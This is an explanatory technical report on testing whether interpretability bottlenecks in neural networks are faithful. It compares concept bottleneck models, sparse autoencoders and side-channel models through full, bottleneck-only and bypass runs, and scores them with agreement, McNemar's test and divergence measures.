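# Testing whether an interpretability bottleneck is faithful by running the model through it and around it

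## Interpretability bottlenecks and two senses of faithful

An interpretability bottleneck is a layer of human-readable content between a model's input and its answer, so that people can trace the answer to it. The content may be named attributes, sparse features or plain text. To test whether the answer comes from that content, researchers can compare the model's results with the bottleneck in use, with the bottleneck bypassed, and with other routes to the answer closed.

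An ordinary neural network that identifies bird species from photographs processes each photograph through many layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers contain the information that distinguishes a crow from a cuckoo, but people can't easily read it from them. A concept bottleneck model splits the task into two steps. Its concept predictor first turns the photograph into values for attributes, called concepts, such as "yellow belly" or "black wings". Its task predictor then uses only those values to predict the species. When the species is wrong, a birdwatcher can check whether the model also got concepts such as belly colour wrong.

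### The 2020 model and its training schemes

Researchers had used human-specified attributes to recognise faces and animals by 2009, but networks trained straight from input to answer soon became more accurate. The modern version comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which converts almost any network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. If g is the concept predictor and f the task predictor, the answer for an input x is f(g(x)).

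Koh and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. The bird task had 11,788 photographs, 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The attribute annotations were noisy, so they replaced them with the majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, every crow was labeled as black-winged. The medical task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

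The two predictors can learn together or apart, and Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and, separately, fits the task predictor to the true concept values. The two parts meet only at test time, when the task predictor has to work from predicted values that may contain mistakes.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor in the same way, then freezes it and fits the task predictor to its actual output, mistakes included.
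- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ favours getting the species right, a large one favours getting the attributes right.

As a control, they trained a standard network that ignored the concepts. They also trained a multi-task network, which learns to predict the concepts but does not compute its answer from them. The knee columns give the root mean square error, which is roughly how far off a typical prediction is.

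| Model | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong | Knee grade, error | Knee concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Multi-task | 16.2% | – | 0.425 | – |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, depending on the training scheme. The standard network has no concept layer, so its concept predictions come from linear probes, which are simple models fitted afterwards to predict each concept from the network's activations. The probes got nearly three times as many bird attributes wrong as the bottleneck models did.

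On birds, the joint model's species error was over four percentage points lower than the sequential model's, while its attribute error was nearly the same. In both models, the task predictor receives a real-valued score for each attribute instead of a plain yes or no. Scores of 2 and 5 both mean "yes", but the task predictor can use the difference between them, and only joint training can shape the scores to suit the species task. Some of the joint model's gain may well come from this extra information. Information that concept values carry beyond the concepts themselves is called leakage.

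*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) states, as a rule of thumb, that joint training gives the best task performance, independent training gives the best concept accuracy, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. The 2020 figures only partly support this. Independent and sequential models learn their concept predictors in the same way, so they have the same concept accuracy, and on the knee data the sequential model performed the task as well as the joint model.

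### Three families of bottleneck

Koh and colleagues' models belong to the family in which the bottleneck is built in during training. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on this family and counted two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025. The design assumes, as they spell out, that the concepts hold all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer. In practice the concepts seldom do. Two species may differ in a way that none of the 112 attributes captures, and then either the model makes more mistakes or the missing information reaches the task predictor by another route. Some designers provide such a route on purpose, by adding a side channel that bypasses the concepts.

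A second family of methods leaves a trained network unchanged and fits the bottleneck afterwards. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) collected 50 pairs of images for each concept, one image with the concept and one without, and ran them through the frozen network. They then found the flat boundary that best separated the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and the concept's value for a new image is how far the image's activations extend along it. A sparse linear task predictor uses these values to predict the class. On the birds, this model identified 58.8% of species correctly, against 61.2% for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues attributed to a list of 170 concepts too coarse for the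 finer classes. The method is practical because the concept examples can come from a different dataset and nobody has to annotate the training images.

Sparse autoencoders also work on a frozen network, usually a language model, but they start without a list of concepts. An encoder turns the activations at one layer into a much longer list of feature values, almost all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the directions of the non-zero features to rebuild the activations. Training penalises both the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations and the amount of feature activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply this method to language models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents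 sparse autoencoders for the Qwen3 models, with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features. A typical setting lets about 80 or 160 features be active at once.

Sparse autoencoder features are named after they are learned. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model generates a description of a feature from passages where it is active. The description is a hypothesis, scored by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", and 0.57, for a feature described mainly as the number 5. Another difference from concept bottleneck models matters for testing, because the language model being studied does not use the rebuilt activations unless an experimenter substitutes them for the originals. The two methods can also be combined. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a concept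 bottleneck that takes its candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder's features and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the feature that best explains the bottleneck's current failures.

In the third family the bottleneck is text. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) has one language model read a student's past answers and write a short summary of what the student knows and gets wrong. A second language model sees only the summary and predicts how the student will do on a given question. With a perfect summary of a simulated student, GPT-4o as the second model predicted 98% of the answers correctly, so writing the summary is the harder step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one copy of a language model to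 describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

### Reliance and meaning

People ask whether the bottleneck is faithful in all these designs, but they do not always mean the same thing by "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They advise against using human-provided labels to test for faithfulness, because an explanation also has to work for the model's wrong answers. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept predictor faithful if its values have the smallest expected error against the true concepts. Testing this requires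 labels for the true concepts. The two papers do not really conflict, since they describe different properties, but readers could easily think they do because both use the same word.

"Faithful" has two senses here, so this report uses a narrower term for each. Reliance is how much the answer depends on what passes through the bottleneck. Meaning is whether the bottleneck's labels accurately describe what passes through it.

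A model can have perfect reliance and no meaning. Suppose the bird classifier has its 112 attribute units and no side channel, and the concept predictor learns to recognise the species outright. It passes the species' number in an alphabetical list to the task predictor in binary code. Eight units are enough, because eight yes-or-no values make 256 combinations and there are only 200 species. The unit labelled "yellow belly" is now 1 for every species with an odd number, whatever the colour of its belly. A linear task predictor can decode this. Every answer depends entirely on the bottleneck, but the attributes that the birdwatcher reads don't describe the bird.

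In the reverse case, the concept predictor gets every attribute right, so "yellow belly" is 1 exactly when the belly in the photograph is yellow. But a second network runs from the photograph straight to the species, and the task predictor gives the attributes a weight of zero. The birdwatcher sees a correct description next to each answer, but the model didn't use the description to reach the answer. The multi-task network in Koh and colleagues' experiments is similar, in that editing a predicted concept doesn't change its answer. It also had the lowest species error of all the models they compared, so the problem can't be detected from accuracy.

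A unit can fail to mean what its label says in more than one way. The simplest is poor detection, where the unit for "yellow belly" often misjudges whether a yellow belly is present. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the model's confidence in its final answers is well calibrated. Leakage is harder to spot because the unit may detect yellow bellies correctly while also carrying other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each unit to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude everything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective. Text descriptions have a similar problem. Šekrst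 and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can hold enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

Comparing runs directly measures only reliance. If all 112 attributes are fixed at constant values, the classifier with the binary code gives the same species for every photograph, while the classifier with the flawless description gives the same answers as before. The comparison therefore favours the model whose labels are nonsense, which is correct for a measure of reliance. Randomly shuffling the names of the 112 attributes would leave every score unchanged, because the scores depend only on the inputs, the concept values and the answers. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how far a model depends on its side channel,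 and explicitly assumes that leakage has already been dealt with, so that the concepts can be treated as interpretable.

Accuracy through the bottleneck sometimes gives indirect evidence about what the concept values mean. In independent training, the task predictor learns from true attribute values, so it would perform poorly if the concept values were a private binary code. Good accuracy therefore suggests that they at least resemble the annotations. But the annotations may not mean quite what their names suggest. In Koh and colleagues' training data, every photograph of a species has the same attribute values, whether or not the relevant part is visible. A concept predictor could do well by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes, so it would output 1 for "yellow belly" even if a yellow-bellied bird was photographed from behind.

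## How the comparison is set up and scored

To measure reliance, researchers compare a model's results with and without its bottleneck, but "without" can mean three things. If the bottleneck was added to a trained network, they can remove it and restore the original activations. They can block the bottleneck and leave only the other routes to the answer. Or they can train a separate model that never had a bottleneck. Papers tend to report each comparison as one score with the bottleneck and one without, although the three comparisons measure different things.

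### Removing, closing and retraining

Removal suits bottlenecks fitted to a frozen network, such as sparse autoencoders, because the network's original activations are still available. The experimenter runs the network once unchanged and once with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of one layer's activations, which is called splicing. If the network predicts the next word less well after splicing, the reconstruction lacks something that later layers use. This comparison measures what the bottleneck loses, but it can't show that the network relies on the bottleneck, since the network normally runs without it.

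Closing the bottleneck suits models with a side channel. The experimenter keeps all the weights fixed and replaces the bottleneck's content with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. If the bird classifier still gets the species right using its side channel, it doesn't need its attribute values. In a model with no side channel, the result is known in advance because every photograph gets the same species.

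Retraining measures the design's effect on accuracy. Koh and colleagues compared networks with different weights and found that bottleneck models were two to seven percentage points less accurate on birds than a standard network. Someone choosing between the two designs needs that number, but it doesn't show how either network reaches its answers.

Judging bottlenecks only by accuracy loss can favor one that has no effect on the model's answers. The bird classifier described earlier has a task predictor that gives its attributes a weight of zero, so a twin trained without the attribute units would be just as accurate. A classifier that has only the attribute units may be several points less accurate than its twin, even though every answer it gives depends on those units.

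### Four runs of the same model

The bottleneck and the side channel can each be open or closed, so the same weights can run in four ways. The table gives the scores for an invented example with 1,000 images split evenly between two classes.

| Run | Bottleneck | Side channel | Images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | open | open | 900 |
| Bottleneck-only | open | closed | 880 |
| Bypass-only | closed | open | 890 |
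| Baseline | closed | closed | 500 |

The baseline run ignores the input and gives every image the same answer, which is right for 500 of the 1,000 images. The other runs are compared with that baseline. The bottleneck-only run gets 880 right, 380 more than the baseline. If 850 of the images belonged to one class, a baseline that always named that class would get 850 right, and 880 would be only 30 more.

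Researchers run the same kind of test on individual parts of language models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, explain that removing a part from a normal run tests whether the part is necessary. Restoring that part alone in a disrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. For a bottleneck, going from the full run to the bypass-only run tests necessity, and going from the baseline run to the bottleneck-only run tests sufficiency. If the full run scores high and the baseline low, the other two runs can form four patterns:

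| Bottleneck-only | Bypass-only | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | The answers depend on the bottleneck, and its content is enough to produce them |
| low | high | The answers come through the side channel |
| high | high | Either route is enough, and the scores leave open which one the full run uses |
| low | low | The model needs both routes together, or the replacement values disrupt it |

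A model may rely on the bottleneck even when it scores low with either route closed. Suppose it has to decide whether a bird's belly and wings have the same colour, with belly colour passing through the bottleneck and wing colour through the side channel. With either route closed, the model can only guess, so both scores fall to the baseline, yet the full run relies on the bottleneck for every answer. Two low scores can also be an artefact, because a replacement value unlike anything from training can disrupt the rest of the computation and lower the score for reasons that have little to do with the missing information.

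Both scores in the invented example are high. Closing the bottleneck lowers the score by only 10 images, while opening it from the baseline raises the score by 380, so the bottleneck is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary. Someone who ran only one test could accurately report either that the bottleneck is nearly enough for the task or that the model barely needs it.

Spliced autoencoders fit the same scheme if we treat the reconstruction error as the side channel, since the original activations equal the reconstruction plus that error. The untouched network is then the full run, and the spliced network is the bottleneck-only run. The usual score for splicing, loss recovered, places the spliced run's loss on a scale between a baseline loss and the full run's loss.

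### Accuracy and agreement

The full run gets 900 images right and the bottleneck-only run gets 880, a gap of 2 percentage points. Sorting the images by which run was right makes it harder to conclude from this small gap that the bottleneck accounts for nearly everything the model does.

| | Bottleneck-only run right | Bottleneck-only run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full run right | 820 | 80 |
| Full run wrong | 60 | 40 |

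The runs give different answers on 80 + 60 = 140 images. With only two classes, the runs also agree whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 820 + 40 = 860 images, or 86%. The accuracy gap is only 20 images because the 60 changes for the worse cancel 60 of the 80 changes for the better. For about one image in seven, someone who worked out the answer from the concept values alone would get a different class from the model's. In 60 of those 140 cases, the concept values led to the right class and the side channel overrode them.

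Two runs that get 900 and 880 of 1,000 images right can have very different levels of agreement. If the bottleneck-only run repeated all the full run's mistakes and added 20 of its own, the two would agree on 98% of the images. If they never made a mistake on the same image, they would agree on 78%. As a baseline, two unrelated classifiers with these accuracies and independent mistakes would agree on about 80% of the images (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804), because both are usually right. Compared with that baseline, 86% is not very impressive for two runs of the same weights.

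Work on compressed language models, which store their weights less precisely or drop some of them to save memory, makes the same distinction. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which compare the compressed model with the original. One of its distance metrics, flips, counts the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the two-class example there are 140 flips, the same as the number of disagreements. With 200 species, the two counts can differ. If the bird is a sparrow, and the full run answers "crow" while the bottleneck-only run answers "cuckoo", the runs disagree, but this isn't a flip because both answers are wrong.

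Agreement directly compares the answers from the full run and the bottleneck-only run, so it catches such cases. It also needs no labels, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice against using human labels to test faithfulness. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is exactly this agreement.

### What McNemar's test adds

A 2-point gap on 1,000 images could be an accident of which images happened to be in the test set. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. Both runs saw the same images, so the images that both got right or both got wrong carry no information about which run is more accurate. Only the other 140 do. If the runs were equally accurate in the long run, those images should split about evenly. With b for the images only the full run got right and c for those only the bottleneck-only run got right, the test statistic is

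(b − c)² / (b + c) = (80 − 60)² / 140 = 400 / 140 = 2.86.

If the two runs were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09), which is above the conventional 5% threshold. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to check whether compression has made a language model less accurate. Its version computes the p-value exactly from the binomial distribution and tests only for a drop in accuracy, which gives about 0.054 on the invented numbers. A 95% interval for the accuracy gap runs from roughly −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the data are consistent with no loss and with a loss of four points. A p-value above the threshold therefore doesn't prove that the bottleneck-only run is as accurate as the full run.

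The test also has nothing to do with how often the runs agree. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives two pairs of classifiers in which one classifier gets ten more predictions right than the other. A split of 11 to 1 is strong evidence that it is better, and a split of 25 to 15 is much weaker evidence. The same thing happens if the invented accuracies stay at 900 and 880 and only the overlap changes:

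| Only full run right | Only bottleneck-only run right | Agreement | McNemar statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 98% | 20.0 | below 0.0001 |
| 80 | 60 | 86% | 2.86 | 0.09 |
| 120 | 100 | 78% | 1.82 | 0.18 |

The difference is most significant in the row where the bottleneck-only run best reproduces the full run. Treating a significant result as evidence against the bottleneck would therefore rank these three cases in reverse. McNemar's test helps decide whether to believe an accuracy gap, but agreement has to be reported alongside it.

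Some disagreement between runs can arise even when the language model is unchanged. Kübler and colleagues point out that its answers can vary with the hardware, or with which other requests the system processes at the same time. This happens even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its most probable word, because tiny rounding errors add up. It is therefore sensible to repeat the full run and measure how often it agrees with itself. An agreement of 86% between two different runs looks worse if the full run agrees with itself 99% of the time than if it does so 90% of the time.

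### Comparing whole output distributions

Agreement depends only on the top answer, but a classifier gives a probability to every class. Suppose the full run gives "crow" a probability of 95% and the bottleneck-only run gives it 55%, with "cuckoo" as the only alternative. The runs agree, even though the second is close to guessing. For another photograph, the two runs give "crow" 51% and 49%, so they disagree over a difference of two percentage points.

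Divergences measure the shift between the two distributions. Write p(y) for the probability that the full run gives to answer y, and q(y) for the probability in the bottleneck-only run. Two common choices are

- total variation, ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common;
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is also 0 for identical distributions but has no upper limit.

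Total variation is 0.40 and KL divergence is about 0.41 for the photograph on which the runs agree, compared with 0.02 and about 0.0008 for the one on which they disagree. So a divergence can reflect a large loss of confidence that doesn't affect agreement, and it stays small when a slight change in probabilities reverses a near tie.

Total variation averaged over many inputs is much easier to translate into changed answers than average KL divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open language models. The most probable next token (a word or part of a word) changed at a share of positions close to the average total variation. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.10 therefore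 meant that the most probable token changed at roughly one position in ten.

KL divergence had no such fixed ratio to the share of changed tokens. A small change shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size but raises KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. The share of changed tokens therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, and the multiplier varied about fourfold across models and texts. Felicio attributes most of the variation between texts to taking the square root after reports have averaged KL divergence over tokens. When two compression methods came from reports on different models or texts and their shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, KL divergence ranked them wrongly in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

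These results may not carry over fully to bottlenecks. Most of the compression methods disturbed the gap between the leading tokens much as random noise would, but closing a route removes particular information and can change the output far more. The warning about KL still seems to apply, because if a bottleneck paper reports only an average KL divergence, readers can't reliably tell how many answers changed.

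Felicio also had both models read the same preceding text at every position instead of letting each continue from its own output. Tests of text bottlenecks and spliced autoencoders need the same control. Two freely written continuations diverge after the first different word, and later differences no longer measure the bottleneck's effect.

Another score, common in work on individual model parts, is the logit difference, which is the logit of one chosen answer minus that of a rival. Logits are a model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. Rai and colleagues generally recommend this measure because it cancels out the effect of any part of the model that raises both scores equally. It works best when the experimenter knows in advance which two answers matter. For a classifier with 200 species, agreement and total variation are more practical.

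### Separately trained twins

Twin comparisons are the most common kind in papers that propose a new bottleneck, and two studies from 2026 show what they can establish. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) graded pain in sheep from 484 photographs of their faces. Their concept bottleneck scores eight facial states, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and a linear task predictor grades the pain from those eight scores alone.

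They also trained models without the bottleneck, using the same data splits and training budget. Their main score was Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the model's grades agree with the true ones beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Always answering "no pain" gives an accuracy of 69% on these photographs but a kappa of 0.

| Model | Kappa | Accuracy |
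|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 80.4% |
| Clinical phrases added to appearance features | 0.578 ± 0.084 | 81.4% |
| Appearance features only | 0.609 ± 0.046 | 83.1% |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five rounds of training, each tested on a different fifth of the photographs. The model with the bottleneck has a kappa 0.054 or 0.085 lower than its twin's, depending on which twin is used. Another variant without a bottleneck reached 0.628, which would widen the gap to 0.104. All of these differences are close to one standard deviation, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán do not claim that any single one is significant. Since every model used the same five splits, subtracting one model's kappa from another's on each split would give a more precise comparison than looking at two overlapping spreads.

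The model in the middle row shows how little such scores reveal about use. It compares each part of the sheep's face with phrases from a clinical pain scale and adds the result to the appearance features, which also reach the answer directly. When the experimenters removed a phrase from the trained model, the logit for the predicted grade changed by only about 0.0001, while the logits were about 1 to 10 in size. The phrases therefore had essentially no effect on the answer, even though the maps of which phrases the model attended to looked orderly. Retraining the model without the phrases gave a kappa of 0.595, against 0.578 with them, a difference well within the noise. That result alone would have been equally consistent with the trained model using the phrases and the retrained model learning to replace them.

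The same study trained the concept bottleneck without concept labels. Kappa hardly changed, at 0.528, but the accuracy of the concept values fell from 80.1% to 10.9%. Compared with the same twins, the two versions lose almost the same amount of performance, but the concept labels are meaningful only in the version trained with them.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, matched their twin more closely to the concept version. They blanked out one verb or auxiliary in a sentence and had Qwen, an open-weight language model, fill it in from its whole vocabulary. In the concept version, small added modules turn the activations at each of 12 layers into 64 concept values, and the prediction uses only these 768 values. The twin started from the same weights and had the same prompts, data and fine-tuning scheme, but no concepts.

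| | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Right word ranked first | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| Right word in the top five | 81.0% | 75.7% |
| Ranked first, auxiliaries only | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| Ranked first, other verbs only | 43.4% | 38.8% |

The concept model scores 1.9 points lower on one measure and 5.3 lower on another. On auxiliaries such as "is" and "have" it leads by 1.3 points, which is no more than its own standard deviation over three training runs. The size of the drop depends on how the bottleneck is trained as well as on its design. When the same team classified 28 emotions in text, the concept model trained from start to finish scored 0.064 below an ordinary fine-tuned network on macro-F1, an average of per-emotion scores that run from 0 to 1. Fitting the concept modules to a network that had already learned the task reduced the gap to 0.014.

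To find out what the Qwen concept model used, Ranjbar and colleagues had to intervene on that model. They ranked its concept values by how much each supported the correct word and set the top ones to zero, which changed 36.1% of the predictions. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen values changed 3.0%. Some concept values had to matter, since the prediction has no other input, but the test shows that the influence sits largely in values the researchers could identify. The twin plays no part in this test, and its accuracy has no effect on the concept model's weights or answers.

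Two separately trained models of the same design already disagree on some inputs, which machine-learning researchers call churn. Disagreement with a twin therefore combines churn with any effect of the bottleneck, so measuring agreement with the twin instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem.

A halfway option keeps the trained concept predictor and fits only a new task predictor to its output. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) does this with the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. It trains a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores, then subtracts the probe's accuracy from the model's. The paper calls the difference the bypass gap. In the easier of two settings, the gap was 3.61 points for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 7.23 points for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers as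 well as a score. In the harder setting, the gap for concept embedding models was 15.31 points.

The paper interprets these gaps as evidence that the models depend on information outside the concept scores. That is plausible for the concept embedding models, since their design lets such information affect the prediction. The smaller gap is more ambiguous, because a linear probe may be a weaker task predictor than the model's own. A probe can also make a gap too small by using information in the scores that the model doesn't use.

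### Matching a teacher instead of the labels

In all these twin comparisons, the labels determine which answers count as right. *AnyBottle* partly replaces the labels with another model's answers. For images, it first trains an ordinary small network, the teacher, on the activations of a frozen image model. The failures that guide its choice of sparse autoencoder features are the parts of the teacher's outputs that the features chosen so far can't account for. Before any features are chosen, the autoencoder can also get extra training, with the removal comparison as the objective. This training lowers the KL divergence between the teacher's output on the original activations and its output on the autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

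A bottleneck chosen this way should reproduce the teacher's mistakes too. If the teacher recognises a species by the branch it tends to sit on, a bottleneck that matches the teacher well needs a feature for branches. The paper acknowledges this and describes the aim of the selection as faithfulness to the teacher rather than correctness.

However, the teacher's answers are used only to choose the concepts. The final task predictor is trained on the true labels, and the paper's main score is the difference in accuracy between the bottleneck and the teacher. Across six image datasets, the bottleneck was on average 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher, ranging from 2.2 points less accurate on skin lesions to 1.1 points more accurate on flowers. As the 1,000-image example showed, two models with such a small difference in accuracy can still give different answers on many images.

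One of the text experiments shows how accuracy can conflict with faithfulness to the teacher. The models sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, such as "methods" and "results". The teacher, a small language model that was only prompted with the question, had an accuracy of about 28% averaged over the five roles, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The bottleneck reached 43.8%. The extra 16 points are welcome in a classifier but a defect in an explanation of the teacher, because the bottleneck must have disagreed with the teacher on at least 16% of the sentences, averaged over the roles.

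## Models with a side channel: switching it off

Concept models with a built-in side channel are the easiest to test with the channel on and off, because their designers chose exactly where the extra information enters. Designers add the channel because concepts seldom cover the whole task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes sorting pictures of clothes into ten classes using eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots are all shoes. Even with perfect concept values, a model using only these concepts has to guess within each group of three. At best, it gets the other four classes and one class from each group right, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%.

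CREAM (short for "concept reasoning model") comes with or without a side channel. The experiments also include a version of the task with three more concepts for the season, which make the description complete.

| | Eight concepts | Eleven concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from true concept values | 60.0% | 100% |
| CREAM without a side channel | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| CREAM with a side channel | 92.4% | 92.4% |
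| Ordinary network, no concepts | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With eight concepts, the side channel adds 35 points and brings the model almost level with an ordinary network, but it adds almost nothing when there are eleven concepts.

A model with a side channel can reach its answer without using the concepts, like the bird classifier that gives its attributes a weight of zero. A readable task predictor doesn't prevent this. In an example from Debot and Marra, a single side-channel neuron holds the answer, and the weights show only that the answer came from an unlabeled neuron.

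### The full run and the bottleneck-only run

Debot and Marra show that many different-looking models of this kind consist of the same three functions. The concept predictor turns the input x into concept values c. The side-channel predictor turns x into z, which may be a long list of numbers, a single number or a choice among rules. The task predictor computes the answer y from c and z together.

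In the full run, which they call default mode, the probability of an answer is

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z),

where the sum covers every combination of c and z. In many models c and z are fixed numbers for each input, and the sum then reduces to a single pass through the task predictor.

The bottleneck-only run, their bottleneck mode, changes one factor. A distribution p(z) that is the same for every input replaces p(z|x):

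p(ȳ|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z) · p(y|c, z).

Suppose the bird classifier gives "black wings" a probability of 100% for a photograph, and the only possible answers are "crow" and "cuckoo". Its side channel is a single binary value, z. For black-winged birds, the task predictor gives "crow" a probability of 80% if z is 1 and 20% if z is 0. For this photograph, z is 1 with a probability of 90%, so the full run gives "crow" 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The bottleneck-only run instead uses how often z is 1 over the whole training set, which is 30%. It gives "crow" 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, so the answer changes to "cuckoo".

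The simplest choice for p(z) is the average of p(z|x) over the training inputs. When z is a long list of numbers, this would require running the task predictor once for every training input, so Debot and Marra use the average z over those inputs instead. They can also learn a replacement during training.

The Sidechannel Independence Score is the agreement between these two runs, so a score of 100% means closing the side channel never changes the answer. On a yes-or-no task with both answers equally common, a score of 60% would be poor, because the runs would agree about 50% of the time by chance.

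### How precise the score is

A test set gives only an estimate of the score. Debot and Marra bound its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent values between 0 and 1. With n test cases, the probability that the measured score is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% with n = 1,000 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043.

A measured score of 60% therefore has a 95% interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. The October 2025 version of the paper uses the same numbers as its example but gives an interval of 58% to 62%. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 4,600 test cases to guarantee an error of at most two points with 95% confidence, and with 1,000 cases it guarantees only about 10% confidence. The inequality is cautious, but the usual normal approximation still gives plus or minus three points. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments,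 though it could matter to someone comparing two models whose scores are a few points apart.

### Penalising disagreement between the runs

Agreement is hard to train on directly because it changes in jumps, only when an answer flips. Debot and Marra's penalty uses a divergence between the two runs' output distributions instead, such as total variation. Training then maximises

log p(y|c, x) + α · log p(c|x) − β · D(full run, bottleneck-only run),

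summed over the training examples. The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards correct concepts. With β at zero this is ordinary training, and raising β makes it more costly for the side channel to change the output.

Penalizing the model for sending information through the side channel could backfire, because the same information may end up hidden in the concept values. To guard against this, Debot and Marra rounded every concept value to yes or no before it reached the task predictor, and they didn't let the task error adjust the concept predictor.

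They tested the penalty on two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled with facial attributes. Three attributes, "male", "young" and "attractive", served as tasks. The others served as concepts, and they don't fully determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, each input is a pair of handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digits and the task is to add them, so the concepts are enough to determine the answer. The five models differed in what the side channel carried and in what the task predictor could compute from the concepts alone.

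| Model | Side channel | Task predictor with concepts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | a list of numbers | can learn any function |
| Concept embedding model | two lists of numbers per concept | can learn any function |
| Linear residual model | a list of numbers | can only add up weighted concepts |
| Deep concept reasoner | a logic rule written for each input | as limited as a weighted sum |
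| Concept memory reasoner | a choice of one rule from a learned list | limited by the number of rules |

The models trained only for accuracy had low scores, so closing the side channel often changed their answers. This was true even of the first two models on MNIST-Addition, although they could have used the concepts to add the digits. Ordinary training doesn't favour the concepts over a side channel that works equally well. With the penalty, these two models reached high accuracy on the sums without relying on the side channel. On CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, the penalty gave a range of compromises between accuracy and independence from the side channel.

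The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast between models trained with and without the penalty, because the two groups' replacements for z were produced differently. Models trained with the penalty learned the replacement during training. For the others, the experimenters substituted the average z after training, so some of the changed answers could come from the unfamiliar average rather than from the loss of information.

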